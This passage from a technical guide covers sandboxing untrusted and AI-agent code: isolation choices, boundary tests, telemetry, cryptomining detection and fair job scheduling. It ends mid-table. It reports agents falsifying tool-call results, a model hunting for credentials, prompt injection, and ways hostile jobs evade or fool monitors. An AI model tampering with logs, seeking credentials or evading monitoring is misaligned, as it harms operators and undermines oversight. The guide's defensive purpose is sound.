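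A longer or stricter list of names might not have stopped this, because the approved server made the forbidden connection. Other measures could have limited the damage. If the sandbox holds no passwords or keys, a leak cannot reveal them. A proxy that reads and rebuilds each request might remove unexpected certificates, although this breaks some legitimate connections. An operator that also runs the approved server can restrict that server's outgoing traffic.

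AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out. AIR co-founder Niv Hoffman said that Vercel did not yet know how to fix it and needed time to find a way. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Until such a flaw is fixed, an operator can require affected tenants to keep secrets out of their sandboxes, and can turn off network access for jobs that do not need it.

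### What one job can leave for the next

Suppose a platform reuses one tenant's sandbox for another to save half a second. The first tenant's job downloads a customer list, which the platform deletes when the job ends. Deleting a file usually removes only its directory entry, so a later tenant with direct access to the disk may be able to recover the contents. The first job may also have left a program running in the background, or replaced a common command with a version that copies the next tenant's passwords.

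Discarding a used sandbox is more reliable than cleaning it, because cleaning requires finding every change the job made, including any that a hostile job has hidden. The platform deletes the whole sandbox and starts the next job from a known, unmodified image. In *This Shit is Hard*, the software-security company Chainguard describes how its own system creates disks and login keys for each job and destroys them when the sandbox closes. An operator can also encrypt each disk with a separate key. Destroying that key makes any remaining data unreadable, so the operator doesn't have to overwrite the whole disk. To avoid the delay of a fresh start, the platform can keep a pool of clean sandboxes running and use each one once.

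A tenant can reasonably reuse a sandbox across its own jobs if no other tenant ever receives it, but any damage will carry over to later jobs. Anthropic warns that malicious instructions saved in an agent's memory or workspace load again each time the agent starts. After an incident, the operator should give the tenant a new sandbox and return only the files the tenant asks for.

**Caches.** A shared cache saves time because many jobs need the same packages, but one job must not be able to change what another receives. The platform can fill the cache itself, check each package against its published fingerprint and give the sandboxes read-only access. If jobs must store their own results, each tenant needs a separate area. A read-only cache would also prevent the kind of message-passing Green describes, as long as jobs cannot influence its contents indirectly, for example by requesting packages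 with chosen names.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a running sandbox, often including its memory. It lets the platform start a sandbox quickly, but it can contain passwords that were in memory when the platform saved it. The operator should therefore create shared snapshots before any tenant's data enters the sandbox. Firecracker's documentation also warns that microVMs started from the same snapshot may begin with the same supposedly random state. Two tenants could then generate identical secret keys, so the platform has to supply fresh randomness to each copy before its job begins.

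**Credentials.** An agent may look for any passwords and keys it can reach. CoSAI notes that early versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model searched for credentials in a part of Linux that exposes information about running processes. The best protection is to keep credentials out of the sandbox. Willison describes how Deno's sandbox service gives the job a placeholder instead of a real key. When the job sends a request to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key. A hostile job can still misuse the key while the sandbox is running, but it cannot copy the key for use elsewhere. If a tool needs a real credential, the platform should issue one that works only for that job and expires soon after the job ends.

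### Choosing the minimum isolation

The table gives a recommended minimum for common types of work, assuming the platform applies the egress rules above in every case and discards each sandbox instead of reusing it for another tenant.

| Workload | Minimum isolation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short formulas or data conversions, with no shell or extra packages | WebAssembly in a restricted process, one process per tenant | The job needs few functions, and the process limits the damage if the runtime fails |
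| One team's routine tests or training tasks | Hardened containers on hosts reserved for that team | An escape would expose only the team's own work, but the hosts must not hold valuable credentials |
| Ordinary code from many customers | gVisor or a small microVM | A single flaw in a shared kernel could expose every customer on the host |
| Jobs that need administrator rights, their own containers or unusual kernel features | A small microVM | The job can control its guest kernel without gaining control of the host |
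| Confidential data from one customer | A small microVM on hosts reserved for that customer | Separate hosts also prevent side channels between customers |
| Agents that look for security flaws, or models with strong hacking abilities | A small microVM on separate machines with no valuable data and no internet access | These agents may find new flaws, so the operator has to plan for an escape |
| Suspect jobs in quarantine | A small microVM on separate hosts, with all egress blocked | The job may be hostile, and the operator needs to preserve the evidence |

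An operator may not know what kind of work a customer will submit, so a general-purpose service should start with the minimum isolation for ordinary code from many customers and move any job that needs more privileges to stronger isolation. The minimum isolation for a single team rises if its models become much better at finding flaws, even if the team and its tasks stay the same.

### Testing the boundary after a change

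Updates to the kernel, virtual machine monitor, sandbox image or network rules can all weaken a job's isolation. The operator should test each change on a separate machine that runs no customer jobs before installing it on the platform. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its container-escape tests inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container still cannot reach real systems. An operator testing microVMs can use a physical machine on an isolated network for the same purpose.

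To test the boundary with the host, the operator can save a new random string in a file on the host before each run and try to read it from the sandbox, as Escape did. Because the string is random and changes each time, a tester cannot pass by guessing it or reusing an earlier answer. A second string in a neighbouring sandbox tests the separation between tenants. To check for leftover data, the operator can have one job write a string to its disk, memory and cache, then have a job from another test account search for it.

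The network test should run with administrator rights inside the sandbox, because a hostile job may obtain them. It tries to reach a website that isn't on the allowed list, the metadata address, an internal service and a neighbouring sandbox. It should use both domain names and IP addresses, and include an allowed domain name that points to an internal address. A server outside the platform records whether any connection or DNS lookup arrives, since an error message inside the sandbox doesn't prove that nothing got out. The operator should also stop the proxy during one run to confirm that traffic stops rather than taking another route.

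A test that always passes may be broken. To check, the operator can run it against a sandbox with a deliberate mistake, such as a missing firewall rule, and confirm that it fails. Chainguard turns every weakness it finds into a permanent test before fixing it, and directs AI agents to attack its own code. Agents can try combinations that a fixed list of tests would miss, but their results depend on how much effort they are allowed. A $2 attempt after each routine change could catch an obvious mistake in the settings. The operator should let a capable agent attack a new type of sandbox for at least 12 hours, as long as the Trail of Bits agent spent, before putting it into service.

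## Detecting abuse while jobs run

A job can mine cryptocurrency for hours without exceeding a cap or attacking its sandbox. To find such a job, the operator needs *telemetry*, the measurements and event records that a platform collects about running jobs. The operator also needs a way to pick out a few suspicious jobs from perhaps a million harmless ones.

### Sources of telemetry

The table starts outside the sandbox and moves inwards. The *hypervisor* is the software that runs virtual machines on a host.

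| Source | Example of a useful record | Can a hostile job falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage | An account's processor-hours per day | No, although the host leaves some work out of the count |
| Network flows at the proxy | The destination, time and size of each connection | No, but it can disguise the traffic |
| Hypervisor or host kernel | Processor load, or patterns in a virtual machine's memory | Only if it escapes from the sandbox |
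| Processes and files in the sandbox | A program opening a password file | Yes, if it takes over the sandbox's kernel, and it can always give programs misleading names |
| The model's tool calls | The command the model requested and the result | The result, yes; the request, only if the platform stores the record where the job can reach it |

Even if a miner disguises its traffic by encrypting its messages and sending them through a relay, the proxy's log still correctly records when the miner connected and how much it sent.

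System calls are harder to record reliably. A program on the host can log every call from an ordinary container, but far fewer from gVisor or a microVM, which handle most calls themselves. Falco, an open-source monitoring program, did not work with gVisor until engineers at Google and Sysdig connected the two, according to InfoQ's *Falco supports gVisor* (2022). gVisor can now report every system call to a program outside the sandbox, according to gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring*.

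An older method interrupts the program at each call. Engineers at Modal found that this can make a program with many calls more than 100 times slower. They were unwilling to slow even new, untrusted customers' programs that much, so they used gVisor's built-in records instead.

A hostile job may have taken over the gVisor kernel that produces these records. gVisor's developers therefore tell operators to validate every message, limit its size and never trust its contents. Each sandbox has its own connection to the monitoring program, so a compromised sandbox cannot corrupt the records of others. An operator can expose some false records by comparing them with measurements taken outside the sandbox. If the trace shows a program sleeping while the host measures two busy cores, the host's measurement is more likely to be correct.

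A *harness* is the software that carries out a model's commands. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) log each command and its reported result in the harness, because one shared function there handles every tool. After each entry, they sign a fingerprint of the log and send it to the user, so any later change to an entry causes a mismatch. They cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR reviewed.

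An agent's own description of its work is even weaker evidence. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which tests instruction files for agents by running them in a sandbox, separates the agent's statements from records of system calls, network traffic and file changes. If the agent writes that it refused to send some data, only the network record can confirm that the data was not sent.

### Detection methods

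A *rule* raises an alarm whenever a fixed condition is met. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, gives the example of a process that tries to open the file where Kubernetes normally stores an access token. If the operator has put no token in the sandbox, the job has no good reason to look for one, and a monitoring program in the kernel can end the process immediately. An agent doing legitimate work might still try the file while working out where it is running, so closing the account would be an overreaction.

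Detection rules written for ordinary servers need adapting for sandboxes. The security company Elastic recommends an alarm when a web service or data-processing program starts a command shell. Inside a sandbox, that alarm would go off constantly because agents routinely start shells, but it remains useful on the control plane's machines. Elastic's rules for detecting password collection and connections to unusual destinations suit sandboxes better. Elastic advises keeping these rules on even for approved agents, which is sensible because prompt injection can make an approved agent act against its owner's interests.

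Rules that check tool calls work only if the log contains the facts they need. Hua and colleagues' rules detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the agent runs that contained one. They missed many violations because the user's permission appeared only in the conversation. When the harness recorded permissions as separate data, detection rose to 79.8 per cent. The rules also wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of runs without a violation. At that rate, a million harmless jobs would produce about 70,000 false alarms.

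A *statistical baseline* compares a tenant's activity with its own past. Suppose the platform refuses an average of 20 requests an hour from a tenant's agents, with a standard deviation of 5. An hour with 60 refusals is eight standard deviations above the average. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* regards such a jump as a strong sign of prompt injection in progress, although a mistyped address in the tenant's latest software could also cause one. New tenants have no past activity to use as a baseline. The start of a training run looks abnormal compared with a quiet afternoon, so the operator should compare it with the start of earlier runs.

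Platforms can use classifiers to score a running job's behaviour as well as to screen submitted code. A typical input is the order of the job's system calls. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) uses this kind of evidence to examine shared AI models, which can contain hidden code. It traces system calls that open files, make connections or start programs, and lists 41 confirmed malicious models on Hugging Face. Behaviour is harder to hide than a suspicious line of code, but hidden code has to run before anyone can observe its behaviour.

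Language models can group related alarms from other detectors. For example, a model could link two alarms from a job meant to draw a chart, one for searching for passwords and a later one for contacting an unknown server. Hugging Face first detected the July intrusion with this kind of help. Elastic lists signs that an AI agent is behind an attack, such as repeating steps that have already succeeded or following a skilled step with a malformed command. These signs are of little use on a code-execution platform, because agents also run most of the legitimate jobs.

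*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on disk copies from ten compromised machines and the alerts from a security product. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts pointed to but often missed intrusions that triggered no alert. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4 per cent across finding the problems and planning repairs. More recent models may do better, but for now it is safer to use a language model to sort alerts than to replace the detectors that raise them. A hostile job can also print text addressed to the model that reads its logs, so the model should not be able to clear an account of suspicion.

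Most of these methods combine records from several sources, as ROME's developers did, so the clocks on the proxy, the hosts and the harness have to be synchronized.

### Signs of mining

Modal's *How to Run Untrusted Code Safely in Production with AI Sandboxes* suggests watching for sudden spikes in resource use. Usage in the hours after a spike is a better sign of cryptocurrency mining, because a miner uses its processors at a steady level, while most agents' sandboxes sit nearly idle between commands. Checking for steady load leaves far fewer sandboxes to investigate, although these will still include long simulations.

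A miner can avoid a load threshold by slowing itself down. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rule flagging any process that used more than 10 per cent of the processor caught only 64 to 81 per cent of miners, depending on the type of miner and the observation time. The paper also reports results for a classifier based on processor use. Its F1 score, which combines missed miners and false alarms and is 100 per cent at best, was 98 per cent when miners ran at half or three-quarters speed, but 33 per cent at a quarter speed or less. However, a miner running at an eighth of full speed needs eight times as many accounts to earn the same amount, which gives the operator more accounts to link to one another.

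High load does not prove abuse on graphics processors either. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) recorded 20 measurements from an Nvidia card ten times a second. An ordinary training workload raised the card's power draw from 45 to 349 watts, kept it 99.7 per cent busy and heated it from 30 to 66 degrees Celsius in about two minutes. An alarm triggered by high temperature and utilisation would therefore flag customers who are using the card as intended. The experiment also included a stand-in for a cryptocurrency miner, but no other tenant was using the card, so the measurements were cleaner than an operator of shared cards could expect.

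**Mining-pool traffic.** Most miners join a *pool*, a service that splits the calculation and the earnings among its members. Encryption hides the content of their messages but not the size and timing. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoCatch*, found that more than half of mining packets were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with fewer than a tenth of ordinary packets. Their system scores each connection on such patterns, then checks suspicious destinations by sending them a mining program's opening message and looking for a reply in the format that pools use.

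The test identified 147 of 149 known pool addresses. These included relays and private pools, so it might well have detected the relay that PURPLEURCHIN used. The two it missed were browser-based mining services, which apparently respond only to registered users. Other pools could adopt the same defence, or miners could pad their packets to change the sizes.

A scanner can look for mining software in a virtual machine's memory, where a miner must be unpacked to run even if its file on disk was encrypted. Google Cloud does this from the hypervisor, without installing anything in the customer's machine. It compares memory with fingerprints of known miners and searches for patterns such as fixed numbers that a mining calculation needs. It also uses hardware counters, which tally processor events such as completed instructions. A miner repeats one calculation, so its mix of events should stay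 unusually constant, but a scientific program with a tight loop can look similar.

Google scans each machine's memory when the machine is created and every 30 minutes after that. This schedule suits servers that run for weeks, but many sandboxes last less than half an hour and would be scanned only at the start, before the job had downloaded anything. An operator who adopts this method for sandboxes should also scan when load has stayed high for a few minutes.

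### How accurate published detectors are

CryptoGuard first counts each kind of system call across a whole host. If the mix looks suspicious, it examines the sequence of calls in each process or container. Park and colleagues tested CryptoGuard on 123 real miners running alongside web servers and databases. CryptoCatch's final test used six hours of encrypted traffic from a university network.

Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, found no public dataset on cryptocurrency mining in the cloud, so they tested six common classifier types on two substitutes, one from internet-connected devices and one from older network attacks. The table gives results for one or more classifiers from each study.

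| Study and data | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: system calls over 30 seconds | 94% or 98%, depending on the type of miner | 0.6% |
| Shi and colleagues: 150 mining connections among 28,074 | 88% | 3.85% before contacting the destination, none after |
| Chakravorty and Elsayed: device traffic, five of the six classifiers | 97% | 3.8% |
| Chakravorty and Elsayed: network attacks, including new types, best classifier | 68% | 2.9% |

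CryptoGuard's figures are the most relevant to sandboxes, but the benign programs in its test were easy to tell apart from miners. None of them compiled software, trained a model or simulated a protein. Most of the miners came from one family, and the first stage was tested on later seconds of the same runs used to train its classifier. The result therefore shows that system calls can reveal a slowed-down miner, but the false alarm rate on a code-execution platform could be much higher than reported.

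Monitoring also uses processing capacity. CryptoGuard raised processor use from 0.29 to 0.35 per cent on a nearly idle machine, but by about 11 per cent on busy servers, which an operator running thousands of sandboxes on a host would notice. A full detection took about 85 seconds, most of it spent collecting data. Observing for 90 seconds instead of 30 did not improve the results.

Chakravorty and Elsayed's most useful findings show how tests can overstate a classifier's accuracy. One classifier was more than 99.99 per cent accurate when given every column of the device data, but it had learned when the attacks took place, because they had been recorded in blocks. Removing the times, addresses and similar details reduced its F1 score for attacks from 99.9 to 59 per cent.

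On the network data, the classifiers were more than 99 per cent accurate when the test contained only types of attack from their training data. When the test also included new types, accuracy fell to between 77 and 80 per cent, and the best classifier missed several of the new types completely. An operator buying a detector should therefore ask how it performed on miners that were not in its training data.

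### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Let *p* be the share of jobs that are abusive, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest jobs it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 daily jobs are abusive, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. It flags 950 abusive jobs and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only 8.7 per cent of its flags are correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 114 people working eight-hour days.

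A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90 per cent of the first detector's flags on abusive jobs and 2 per cent of its flags on honest ones. That leaves 855 abusive jobs and about 200 honest ones, so about 81 per cent of the remaining flags are right, and 11 people could review them. However, the number of missed abusive jobs rises from 50 to 145. If abuse were ten times rarer, the same two checks would leave about 86 abusive jobs and 200 honest ones, and only 30 per cent of the flags would be right.

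This calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently, but they may not. If the first detector measures steady processor load and the second is a language model reading a graph of the same load, a protein simulation will probably fool both. If the second check confirmed the flags on half of the 9,990 honest jobs instead of 2 per cent, only about 15 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. The operator can find out by measuring the second check's error rate on jobs that the first has already flagged, which may be much higher than its error rate on ordinary jobs.

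CryptoCatch shows the benefit of combining different kinds of evidence. Its first stage correctly flagged 132 mining connections, but its false alarm rate of 3.85 per cent implies about 1,075 false alarms, so only 11 per cent of its flags were correct. Contacting the flagged destinations removed every false alarm and kept all 132 correct flags. This helps because a video call may produce packets the same size as a miner's, but its server won't reply like a mining pool.

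If a detector makes no errors on about 28,000 harmless connections, its true false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 9,000. At that rate, 999,000 harmless jobs a day with one connection each would produce 111 false alarms a day.

### The cost of delay

The operator can often reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but abusive jobs keep running while it waits. Suppose a miner has a thousand accounts that use two processors each, the size of the free GitHub machines in Morin's estimate. At $0.05 per processor-hour, the accounts cost the operator $100 an hour. The operator loses $600 if it stops them after six hours, compared with about $17 if it stops them after ten minutes.

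The gap matters more if the miner keeps replacing its accounts. At PURPLEURCHIN's peak rate of five new GitHub accounts a minute, a six-hour delay would leave 1,800 undetected accounts running at once, at a cost of $180 an hour. A ten-minute delay would leave 50, at a cost of $5 an hour.

Cutting detection time from ten minutes to one would save only another $15 on the original thousand accounts. That isn't worth interrupting even a few more paying customers, so an operator can usually wait for a second sign of mining. But a job can copy a password file in milliseconds, so the operator should block egress on the first good evidence of theft and investigate afterwards.

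### Linking accounts by their behaviour

When a cryptocurrency miner spreads its work across many accounts, each job may look harmless. The Record's *Crypto mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* reports that in 2021, miners submitted huge numbers of jobs from dozens of accounts to get around abuse detection at Sourcehut, a service that builds software. An engineer at a similar service said that miners also paid for small accounts, which were cheaper than renting the same computing power directly. Comparisons of jobs across accounts should therefore include paid accounts.

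Names are a poor way to connect accounts. Unit 42 found that PURPLEURCHIN's operators generated random names for their accounts and projects. They also used more than 40 cryptocurrency wallets. But they produced their job files from a template. In one version, every file contained 64 jobs, and each job picked one of the same five configurations at random. A platform operator who ignored the names and compared the structure of the files would have seen thousands of near-copies.

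Other useful links between accounts are a shared sandbox image, payment card or network destination, and similar times of signing up and starting work. The rarer the shared feature, the stronger the evidence that the accounts are related. Thousands of unrelated customers use the standard Python image, so sharing it isn't evidence that accounts are related. But if only 40 accounts use a particular image and 38 of them signed up within the same 20 minutes, coincidence is very unlikely, because there are 72 such periods in a day.

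A programming class could produce the same pattern, so the operator also has to look at how the jobs run. Students' jobs are usually short and stop when the lesson ends, whereas 38 accounts that each keep two processors busy all night are probably using all 76 processors for one purpose. The operator can apply the load threshold to the group's total, which also catches miners that slow each job down.

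Grouping is also the best way to find miners on services with very short jobs. A 30-second job ends before a detector that needs 85 seconds can finish, but a thousand such jobs in a row from linked accounts leave a clear record in the usage data.

Chains of weak links can cause serious mistakes. If account A shares a card with B, B shares a university address with C, and C shares an image with D, a program that follows every link will group A with D even though they have nothing in common. Requiring at least two different kinds of link between each pair of accounts avoids most of these errors.

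### Customer privacy

If a hospital used a code-execution platform to analyse patients' records, the operator would hold those records in the sandbox's memory, and perhaps also in the model's tool calls and the job's output. Collecting everything in case it helps detect abuse would create a second copy of the data that an intruder could steal.

Operators can detect much abuse without reading message content. CryptoCatch detects cryptocurrency mining using only the addresses, ports, protocol, timing and size of traffic. This is less intrusive than reading messages, but a list of the websites that a customer's agents contact can still reveal a confidential project. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that CryptoCatch cannot distinguish a researcher studying mining from someone doing it for money, so the operator may have to ask the customer.

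Memory scanning is much more intrusive. Google Cloud says that automated systems process the contents, that it encrypts them in transit, and that it analyses only what it needs to detect threats. The scan runs in the machine's region, but Google may store the findings elsewhere. Customers can rent *confidential* virtual machines, which encrypt their memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it, and Google therefore cannot scan them for miners. An operator that offers similar machines has to rely on usage and network records, and can reasonably reserve them for customers whose identity it has verified.

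A fair arrangement is to collect usage and network records for every job and examine content only after an alarm. The operator should limit which employees can open the content, log each time they do, and delete it after a fixed period unless an investigation needs it. Customers should be able to read in advance what the platform records and how long it keeps those records. If a customer builds a product on rented sandboxes, the people who use that product also need this information, because the data is theirs.

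### Testing detectors with planted jobs

An operator rarely knows how much abuse a detector has missed. The operator can estimate this by planting harmless jobs that imitate abuse and counting how many trigger an alarm. To imitate mining, a job can perform the same calculation as a real miner and exchange the usual messages with a server that the operator controls, without earning coins or contacting a third party.

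The test also needs legitimate jobs that closely resemble the abusive ones. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which evaluates a program for finding unauthorised AI agents on company computers, calls these *behavioural twins*. Each twin had the same script, processes and timing as an agent, but contacted an ordinary service such as the Python package index instead of a language model. A detector that flagged both was responding to the script's general behaviour. For mining, a twin could keep the processors equally busy and send messages of the same size to a server that records a simulation's progress.

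A test of a detector should also include ordinary work. *Detecting Shadow AI* repeated five common tasks, including installing packages and building software, and emptied the cache each time so that the tasks used the network. It also targeted a known weakness of its detector with a harmless program that had inherited a setting pointing to an AI service. An operator can build similar cases from past false alarms.

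If 95 of 100 planted jobs trigger an alarm, the true detection rate is probably between about 89 and 98 per cent. The planted jobs should include miners that run slowly, miners spread over many accounts and at least one type that the detector has never encountered. Jobs controlled by an agent should each be run more than once, because the agent may act differently next time. *The Devil Wears Markdown* likewise notes that a single run without malicious actions does not show that a suspicious instruction file is harmless.

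gVisor's developers provide a tool that records the system calls from one run and replays them as often as needed. This lets an operator check every new version of a detector against the same evidence. But a replay tests only the detector, so some planted jobs should go through the whole platform, from submission to the alarm on an employee's screen. The operator should time each one, and keep planted jobs out of the data from which the baselines and classifiers learn.

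The operator should also switch off the monitoring program on one test host. If nobody receives an alarm about the missing records, a hostile job that disables monitoring would go unnoticed.

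## Sharing workers so that one tenant's backlog does not delay the rest

A tenant can delay everyone else without doing anything that a detector should flag. Suppose a platform has 100 workers and a single queue, and runs jobs in order of arrival. Each job takes ten seconds, so the platform finishes ten jobs a second. If one tenant submits 36,000 jobs and another submits one job a moment later, the second tenant waits an hour for that job to start.

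If the platform takes tenants in turn instead, the single job goes to the next free worker. It waits at most ten seconds, and usually a fraction of a second because the workers finish at different times. This delays the large tenant's last job by about a tenth of a second.

Ordinary web applications have the same problem. Several customers of Sidekiq, a program that runs background jobs, had asked about it. *Workload Isolation with Queue Sharding*, by Sidekiq's developer, Perham, gives the example of a user whose 100,000 low-priority jobs hold up everyone else's for an hour or two.

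Adding workers is only a partial solution. According to AWS's *Amazon SQS fair queues*, adding enough workers for every burst on a busy queue is impractical, and a backlog can form while the new ones start. The backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. In an example from *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, an article in the Amazon Builders' Library, an operator takes 30 minutes to stop a surge that brings in ten times as much work as the system can handle. The system then needs about 300 minutes to clear the backlog.

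### Limits on each tenant

The simplest defence is to limit how fast each tenant can submit jobs. Many services use a *token bucket*, which gains tokens at a fixed rate up to a maximum and loses one for each job. In an example from the programming site freeCodeCamp, the bucket holds ten tokens and gains two a second, so a tenant who has been idle can submit ten jobs at once and then two a second. A counter that resets every minute is cruder, because a tenant can use one minute's allowance just before the reset and the next minute's just after it.

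When the bucket is empty, the platform can hold the job back or reject it. E2B lets free users create one sandbox a second and Pro users five, according to its *Billing & limits*. It returns an error for requests above its limits, with the number of seconds to wait. Without that number, an agent might retry at once and add to the load. Daytona advises customers to double the delay after each failure, from one second to two, four and eight.

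A rate limit works well only if jobs are similar in length. The number of jobs running at once equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average duration, a rule known as *Little's law*. A tenant limited to one job a second therefore needs ten workers if each job takes ten seconds, but 3,600 if each takes an hour.

A platform can cap a tenant's simultaneous jobs without knowing how long they will run. A tenant with a cap of 20 never holds more than 20 workers, whether its jobs last a second or a day. Vercel allows 10 sandboxes at once on its free plan and 10,000 on its paid plans. The cap should count open sandboxes, not just running commands, because a sandbox still occupies memory while its agent waits for the model.

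Fixed limits of either kind can leave workers idle. If the tenant with 36,000 jobs is the only one active at 3 a.m., a cap of 20 leaves 80 workers idle, and the work takes five hours instead of one. The same cap may be too high at noon, when 50 tenants can together request 1,000 workers. AWS warns about both problems in its guidance on systems that run agents.

Vercel limits how many virtual processors a team can add each minute and raises that limit with continued use. Until August 2026, teams on its Pro plan could add 200 a minute, according to *Vercel Sandbox now supports 10,000 concurrent sandboxes and 5,000 vCPUs per minute* (Lienard, Codina Segura and Tuttle, 2026). The limit now starts at 150 and rises by 500 for each minute of continued use, up to 5,000. A team can start 10,000 two-processor sandboxes in about ten minutes, compared with 100 minutes at the old rate. But the limit drops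 back to 150 after ten minutes without a new sandbox, so a training run that needs a large batch every 20 minutes could start each batch slowly.

### Taking tenants in turn

*Fair queueing* means choosing the next job so that each tenant gets its share, however many jobs it has submitted. In the simplest form, *round robin*, each tenant has its own queue and the platform takes one job from each in turn. If three tenants share 100 workers and one needs only 20, the other two get 40 each. The main advantage over fixed limits is that no worker sits idle while a job is waiting.

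Many job-processing programs cannot handle thousands of queues that come and go. In *Fair by design*, the software company Evil Martians suggests using a separate scheduler that keeps a list of waiting jobs for each tenant and moves a few at a time into a common queue whenever the workers are running low on jobs. The workers need no changes. The common queue has to stay short because a new tenant's job still waits behind everything already in it.

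Round robin divides worker time evenly only if all jobs are about the same length. If one tenant's jobs take ten seconds and another's take ten minutes, giving each tenant the same number of jobs gives the second 60 times as much worker time. *Efficient Fair Queuing using Deficit Round Robin* (Shreedhar and Varghese, 1995) solved the equivalent problem for network packets of different sizes.

In deficit round robin, each tenant receives a fixed amount of credit per turn and can carry over what it doesn't use. The original example counts bytes, but it also works with seconds of worker time. Suppose the credit is 500 seconds, and a tenant's first two jobs need 200 and 750 seconds. On the first turn, the platform runs the 200-second job and the tenant keeps 300 seconds of credit, too little for the next job. On the second turn, the tenant has 800 seconds, so the platform runs the 750-second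 job and 50 seconds remain. A tenant whose queue empties loses its credit, so it can't save up credit during a quiet week and then flood the platform. An operator can double a tenant's share by doubling its credit per turn.

*Weighted fair queueing* calculates when each job would finish if all waiting tenants could run at once, each at a speed proportional to its weight. It then runs the job with the earliest calculated finish. For each job,

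start = max(V, previous finish)

finish = start + length / weight.

V is a clock that measures how much service each waiting tenant should have received so far, and the previous finish is the calculated finish of the same tenant's last job. Suppose two tenants each submit many ten-second jobs when V is 0. Tenant A has a weight of 1, so its jobs have calculated finishes of 10, 20 and 30. Tenant B has a weight of 2, so its jobs have calculated finishes of 5, 10, 15, 20 and so on, and the scheduler runs two of them for each of A's. A tenant that returns after a break starts from the current value of V, so it gets no extra service for the time it was away.

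Both methods require a job's length before it runs, but a platform can't measure a script's running time in advance as a router can measure a packet's size. In *2DFQ*, Mace, Bodik and colleagues (2016) found that the resources used by requests to Microsoft's Azure Storage varied by a factor of up to 10,000 and were hard to predict. A code-execution platform can use the job's time limit as an upper bound, counting the full limit against the tenant's share when the job starts and subtracting the unused part at the end. This is safe, but it penalises tenants whose jobs usually finish well before the limit. An estimate from the tenant's recent jobs is fairer to them, but if it is much too low, the scheduler may start many long jobs together and fill every worker.

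Long jobs can also delay short ones when the lengths are known. In an example from Mace and colleagues, two workers serve four tenants. A and B submit one-second jobs, and C and D submit ten-second jobs. The usual fair schedulers run C's and D's jobs at the same time, so A and B wait ten seconds and then get a rapid series of turns, although every tenant receives an equal share over several minutes. Mace and colleagues' scheduler tends to keep long jobs on one worker and short jobs on the other, so A and B wait only about a second between turns. It treats tenants with unpredictable jobs as if all their jobs were long.

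In simulations based on Azure's records, this reduced the delay for the slowest 1 per cent of requests up to 100-fold. Those requests were storage operations rather than programs, but a platform that runs both quick calculations and long test suites should benefit in the same way.

### Fewer queues than tenants

With a million accounts, a separate queue for each can use a lot of resources. In *SFQ* (February 2026), the AWS engineer Marc Brooker favours *stochastic fair queueing*, which uses a fixed number of queues. A hash function turns each tenant's identifier into an apparently random number that determines the tenant's queue, and workers take jobs from the queues in turn.

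A small tenant assigned to the same queue as the 36,000 jobs still has to wait behind them, but with 1,000 queues this happens to only about one tenant in a thousand. McKenney's 1990 paper *Stochastic Fairness Queuing*, which introduced the method for network traffic, suggests having five to ten times as many queues as active users.

McKenney simulated 20 senders, one of which sent as much as the other 19 together. The table shows the ratio between the service received by the worst-treated sender and the best-treated one, so a perfectly fair method would score 1.

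| Method | Fairness |
|---|---|
| One first-come queue | 0.095 |
| Stochastic, 160 queues | 0.81 |
| Stochastic, 1,000 queues | 0.86 |
| A separate queue for each sender | 0.98 |

If the hash function never changed, an unlucky tenant would share a queue with a noisy neighbour permanently, so the platform has to change it from time to time. McKenney recommends waiting at least twice as long as the queues take to empty between changes, because a heavy sender can briefly occupy two queues after each one. That interval is very short on a network, but with an hour's backlog of jobs it would be at least two hours, and a small tenant could be stuck for most of that time.

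Brooker therefore also describes a variant in which each tenant has two or more queues (a use of shuffle sharding) and each new job joins the shortest. If one of a small tenant's queues has a large backlog, the tenant's new jobs go to another. AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs, assigns jobs this way, according to the Amazon Builders' Library. Brooker notes that this protects tenants only when a small proportion of customers are noisy. If a third of the queues were full, about one tenant in nine would have both of its queues full.

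These methods divide turns between queues without regard to job length, so they also need deficit round robin, as Shreedhar and Varghese proposed. A platform with a few thousand active tenants probably doesn't need hashing, because one scheduler can easily keep a list for each tenant in memory and only has to visit the lists with jobs waiting.

### Jobs that need different mixes of processor and memory

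Giving tenants equal numbers of workers does not always give them equal shares, because one tenant's jobs may use a lot of memory and another's a lot of processor time. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed comparing tenants by their *dominant share*, the largest fraction a tenant holds of any one resource. Whenever there is room, the scheduler starts a job for the tenant with the smallest dominant share.

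In an example from a talk by Ghodsi and colleagues, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of tenant A's jobs needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of tenant B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. One of A's jobs takes 11 per cent of the processors but 22 per cent of the memory, so memory is A's dominant resource. B's dominant resource is processors, because one of its jobs takes a third of them.

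| Next job | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | Processors free | Memory free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 0% | 8 | 14 GB |
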